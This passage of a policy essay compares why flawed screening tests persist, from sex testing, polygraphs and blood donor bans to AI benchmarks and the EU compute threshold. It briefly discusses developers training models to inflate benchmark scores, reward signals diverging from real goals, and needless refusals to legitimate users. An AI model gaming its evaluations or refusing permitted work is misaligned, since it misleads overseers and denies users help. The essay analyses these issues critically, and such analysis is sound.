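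Sex testing does not look locked in, because the cheek smear was cheap and the IOC changed the laboratory method in 1992, dropped testing in 1999 and adopted it again in 2026. Increasing returns can also help reformers. When blood services relaxed their rules, each change produced safety data that made the next one easier. Page (2006) complains in *Path Dependence* that people now apply the term to almost any process that shows evidence of increasing returns. A long-lived test is therefore weak evidence for Pierson's theory unless someone can identify what made the test harder to abandon.

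### Hidden errors, side benefits and interested parties

Some tests last because nobody compares their results with an independent measure of the trait they are meant to detect. This explains much of the chromosome test's long record of apparent success. The agencies that screen staff with polygraphs also did not collect the data needed to calculate an error rate. But institutions can look for hidden errors. The ADVANCE study, for example, recruited men whom US blood centres would have turned away and found that many reported low-risk behaviour. No comparable study follows up people who fail a polygraph.

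Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, describes how errors in AI benchmarks could become hard to notice. Developers improve models on a benchmark, people come to define the ability as whatever the benchmark measures, and then nobody has a separate idea of the ability against which to judge the score. Kalaitzidis thinks the target itself changes, whereas under Goodhart's law the target stays the same and the measure drifts away from it.

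He proposes that evaluators first state what an ability requires, then ask whether a system without it could pass the benchmark or a system with it could fail. Checking for both errors is sensible, but the paper supports its wider claim mainly with theory and one worked example, a proposal for machines that learn by themselves. Its description of a closed loop fits biology question sets poorly. Active Site's laboratory trial measured work with cells and DNA, and its results differed sharply from what people had expected based on question-set scores.

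A test can also have benefits that don't depend on its accuracy. Polygraphs may deter spies and draw out admissions, and a compute threshold spares small companies whether or not it identifies dangerous models. A test can last without such benefits, though. The US ban on gay and bisexual blood donors lasted for decades, although turning away healthy men did not help patients and left the blood service with fewer donors.

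The same ban lasted even though no supplier profited from it. In other cases, interested parties clearly mattered. Covis fought to keep Makena on sale, polygraph examiners defend their accuracy figures, and AI companies advertise high benchmark scores. Interested parties can also work against a test, as when France and Germany sought a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.

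### The case for keeping an imperfect test

People may have kept a test for a long time simply because they had nothing better, though all these explanations treat its survival as a problem. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis make the general argument, which Pierson reports in order to answer it. They say that if people did the best they could with what they knew, it is unreasonable to call the outcome inefficient merely because hindsight reveals a better one. In their view, a bad path matters only if it is *remediable*, meaning that someone could feasibly have improved on it. They think remediable mistakes are rare in markets because investors can profit by backing whatever will work better in the long run.

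Pierson replies that this safeguard is weak in politics, where nobody can patent a better institution or sell shares in it. He also points out that an unavoidable mistake can still explain why a society developed as it did. But he accepts that remediability is probably the right standard for policy. By that standard, a critic has to show both that an institution's test makes errors and that the institution had a better option.

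The comparison can be written down. Let *F* be the number of people wrongly flagged and *P* the number wrongly passed. Let *a* and *b* be the harm done by each such error, and *K* the cost of running the test. The total harm is

$$H = aF + bP + K$$

The institution should keep its test if no available alternative, including no test, would have a lower *H* once the cost of switching is added.

This makes the polygraph easier to defend than it seems from its error rates. In the National Research Council's example, the lenient cutoff catches 2 spies and wrongly flags 39 loyal employees. Ignoring running costs, that is better than no test if missing a spy does more than about 20 times as much harm as wrongly flagging an employee. With the suspicious cutoff, missing a spy must do more than about 200 times as much harm. One spy in a nuclear weapons laboratory could easily do that much damage, so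 a large number of false alarms does not by itself prove that screening is a mistake.

However, the calculation favours the polygraph, because it uses an accuracy figure that the National Research Council considered too high and assumes that an agency catches every spy who fails. If the investigation that follows exposes only one in four of them, the two figures rise to about 80 and 800. The calculation also compares the polygraph only with doing nothing, although an agency could spend the money on making secrets harder to steal. If officials relax other precautions because everyone has passed a polygraph, the test could increase the number of successful spies.

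Other tests are easier to defend, because a better measure did not exist or would have come too late. That was true of the blood ban in 1985. It is still true of compute thresholds, which apply before anyone can test the model, and of question sets and surrogate endpoints when a full trial would take too long.

Replacing a test too quickly can also make things worse. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, turned out to have the same kinds of fault, and the IOC's DNA test repeated the main injustice of the cheek smear. An institution may be right to wait for a thoroughly checked alternative, even if waiting makes it look stubborn.

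### How to tell good reasons from inertia

An institution with good reasons for keeping a test should want to know how often it errs, unless the answer is not worth the effort of finding it. British blood services took part in research into better questions to ask donors, and the FDA funded a similar study in the United States. The National Research Council, however, found no serious effort to establish what the polygraph measures. Secrecy does not fully explain this, because agencies could have collected error rates without publishing them.

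A well-reasoned rule should also change when its justification does. US blood centres began testing for HIV's genetic material in 1999, which made a man's sexual history from the 1980s almost irrelevant to the window period. The FDA ended the lifetime ban in 2015, sixteen years later. Caution could justify a few years of delay while data came in from Australia, but the full delay looks more like inertia.

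The best evidence comes from comparing two institutions. The governing body of world athletics stopped routine sex testing by 1992, after concluding that doping control would reveal any man disguised as a woman. The IOC also had doping control and access to the same research, but it kept testing for another seven years. It may have understood the purpose of the test differently, but it would then have needed to show that a chromosome test served that purpose, and the geneticists had explained why it did not.

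Inertia can't explain why an institution adopts a test when there is already evidence against it. The US Department of Homeland Security recently introduced department-wide polygraph screening, perhaps out of fear of leaks or a belief in deterrence. The IOC's return to genetic testing was also a new decision, but a more defensible one, because the new policy readmits women with complete androgen insensitivity and draws on research about male development that the earlier policy did not use.

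### What separated the dropped tests from the others

The table compares the pressures on each test. Its durations depend on when one thinks the contrary evidence became strong. Counting from Albert de la Chapelle's first letter in 1982, rather than his 1986 article, would add four years for the chromosome test.

| Test | Main pressures to keep it | Weak pressures | Time kept after strong contrary evidence | What ended or changed it |
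|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome test | Hidden errors, reassurance, visible procedure | Switching costs, suppliers | About 6 years in athletics, 13 at the IOC | A narrower purpose in athletics, the Athletes' Commission at the IOC |
| *SRY* test since 2025 | Demand for one impersonal rule, hidden errors | Switching costs | Too early to say | Nothing yet |
| Polygraph screening | Blame, visible procedure, hidden errors, admissions, examiners' interests | Impersonal numbers | 23 years so far, but 3 at the Energy Department | Scientists' protests and Congress, at the Energy Department only |
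| US blood donor ban | Blame after earlier infections | Side benefits, suppliers | 16 years to the end of the lifetime ban, 24 to individual questions | Safety data, campaigners, a replacement tried abroad |
| Surrogate endpoints | Companies' interests, patients' demand, hidden errors | Blame for one error only | 37 years so far for surrogates in general, 2.5 for Makena after the FDA proposed withdrawal | A compulsory second trial, for Makena |
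| EU compute threshold | Impersonal number, early use, relief for small companies | Suppliers | About 2 years so far since reasoning training weakened the link | Nothing yet, but the Commission planned a review |
| Biology question sets | Speed, visible procedure, hidden errors | Switching costs | Less than a year so far | Nothing yet, though leading models have saturated some sets |
| SWE-bench Verified | Comparison with older scores, marketing | Blame, hidden errors | None at OpenAI, months elsewhere | An audit, levelling scores, a replacement |

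The last three entries in the duration column should be read with some caution. The laboratory trial weakened the case for biology question sets but did not prove them useless. Reasoning models weakened the case for using compute to rank ability more than the case for using it as a first-stage filter.

Whether a replacement was ready is a better guide to which tests were dropped than whether there were organised objectors or visible harm. Athletics could rely on doping control, blood services had new questions for donors, and OpenAI had another benchmark to recommend. Agencies that use polygraphs have no better lie detector, and the Commission has no other measure that works before training.

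Organised opposition is a poor guide to whether a test will be dropped, because it is common both for tests that lasted and for tests that were dropped. Geneticists, lawyers and athletes' groups oppose the current *SRY* test, but the IOC has kept it. Visible harm is an even worse guide. The CIA kept using the polygraph despite several hundred unresolved cases. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified although nobody had shown that it caused an accident.

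A replacement is not always enough, since the IOC kept testing for seven extra years. It may not be necessary either. The FDA withdrew Makena without an equivalent drug to offer, because the law required evidence that Makena worked. The next factor seems to be whether the objectors have influence inside the institution. De la Chapelle's letters changed little for years, but the IOC listened to its own athletes, and the Energy Department could not easily replace its weapons scientists.

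However, objectors may have produced some of the replacements that seem to explain why tests were dropped. Campaigners helped design the new British blood rules, and athletics did not find an alternative until it decided that it only needed to catch men disguised as women.

Eight cases are too few to show how much each factor matters. Three factors that are each present or absent can combine in eight ways, so there is only one case per combination on average, and a determined writer could make several theories fit. The cases also aren't independent, because the same sports bodies ran both sex tests and a few companies dominate the three AI cases. All eight are well-known disputes, so they leave out tests that institutions quietly dropped after a first bad result. Including those tests would probably make institutions look quicker to learn.

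### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI tests may not last as long as polygraphs, because models quickly outgrow them. A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models' scores are so close together that the differences mean little. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

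But developers drop a saturated benchmark because it is too easy, so one that measures the wrong trait can stay in use as long as scores have room to rise. A kind of test can also stay in use after a particular version is dropped. When developers replace one set of biology questions with a harder set, much as the IOC replaced the cheek smear with a DNA test, correct answers may be no better as evidence of danger than before. The compute threshold is part of a law, so it will not saturate in this way.

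Correcting an AI test may be harder because nobody can safely observe the worst outcome. The polygraph is the closest case among tests of people, since spies are rare and may stay hidden for years. With software benchmarks, programmers can check whether a test rejects correct code, but it is harder to check whether skill at fixing bugs predicts the ability to run a research programme.

AI developers also choose the tests for their own models, run them and interpret the results. Drug companies run their own trials too, but the FDA reviews the data and can refuse approval. Most AI developers don't need a regulator's approval before release, although the EU can now demand information and evaluate models itself.

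A developer can train a model to score higher on a benchmark, whereas athletes could not change their chromosomes to pass a sex test. A spy who learns to beat the polygraph is a closer comparison, but that changes only one person's result, while training on similar questions raises the score of every copy of the model. Ulurmak and Kurban see the same problem in benchmark scores and in the rewards used to train models, because pressure to improve either measure can expose its difference from the real goal. They warn that a suspicious result doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Someone would have to test the model on new tasks or under different conditions to find out.

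Wrongly flagging a model also does different harm from wrongly flagging a person. A woman who failed the chromosome test could lose her career and see her medical history in the newspapers. When a test wrongly flags a model, the company pays for extra safeguards, and some users get refusals or wait longer for a release. These harms are real, especially for scientists whose legitimate questions the model won't answer, but no person is publicly humiliated. That is a reason to accept more false alarms from AI tests than from tests of people.

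Companies can also complain far more effectively than the people in the earlier cases. A flagged company has lawyers, can contest the result under the EU's AI Act and may have its government's support. The people a wrongly passed model might harm do not know they will be affected until something happens. Political pressure on AI tests may therefore favour leniency, whereas in sport and government security the wrongly flagged had trouble being heard. Users who receive needless refusals are an exception, because they are scattered, like loyal employees who fail a polygraph, and so find it harder to make themselves heard.

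### Which remedies would help

A second-stage review can correct wrong flags if it is accurate and takes place, as happened at the 1996 Olympics but seldom before. No accurate second test exists for disloyalty. AI models should be easier to review, since an examiner can question a model thousands of times without invading anyone's privacy. The AI Act requires further evaluation of models above the compute threshold, but leaves most of it to the company. Independent evaluators would make the evaluation more credible, especially if they also examined some models below the threshold.

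Publishing error estimates takes far fewer resources. Blood services publish estimates of how many infected donations their tests miss, so critics and regulators can argue about the same figures. AI research often lacks even basic information of this kind. A review of 445 articles about benchmarks, cited by Ulurmak and Kurban, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. But publication alone may change little. The polygraph's weaknesses have been public since 2003, and several agencies have since expanded their polygraph programmes.

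At present, a test stays in use until an official makes a successful case for ending it. If it had an expiry date, its supporters would have to justify renewing it. However, a useful test might disappear because of a missed deadline, or renewal might become another of the ceremonies Meyer and Rowan describe. For AI rules, the law would also have to specify what replaces an expired test. If companies' duties simply ended when a compute threshold expired, the companies would have an incentive to delay its replacement.

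Mandatory validation is the most promising of these remedies because it produces evidence that the institution would otherwise lack. But as the Makena case showed, the study can be slow when the company responsible for it can keep selling its product. A rule for AI tests could assign the study to someone other than the developer and require it to be under way before anyone relies on the test. The rule could also require stricter precautions until the results arrive, and end the test's authority if they are late.

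That would work best for biology question sets, which researchers can compare with laboratory trials on harmless organisms. It would be harder for tests of automated research, because nobody has agreed on a criterion. A trial of one generation of models may also be weak evidence about the next, so validation would have to be frequent, and someone would have to pay for it. Requiring it anyway would at least stop developers and regulators from counting a lack of evidence against a test in its favor.
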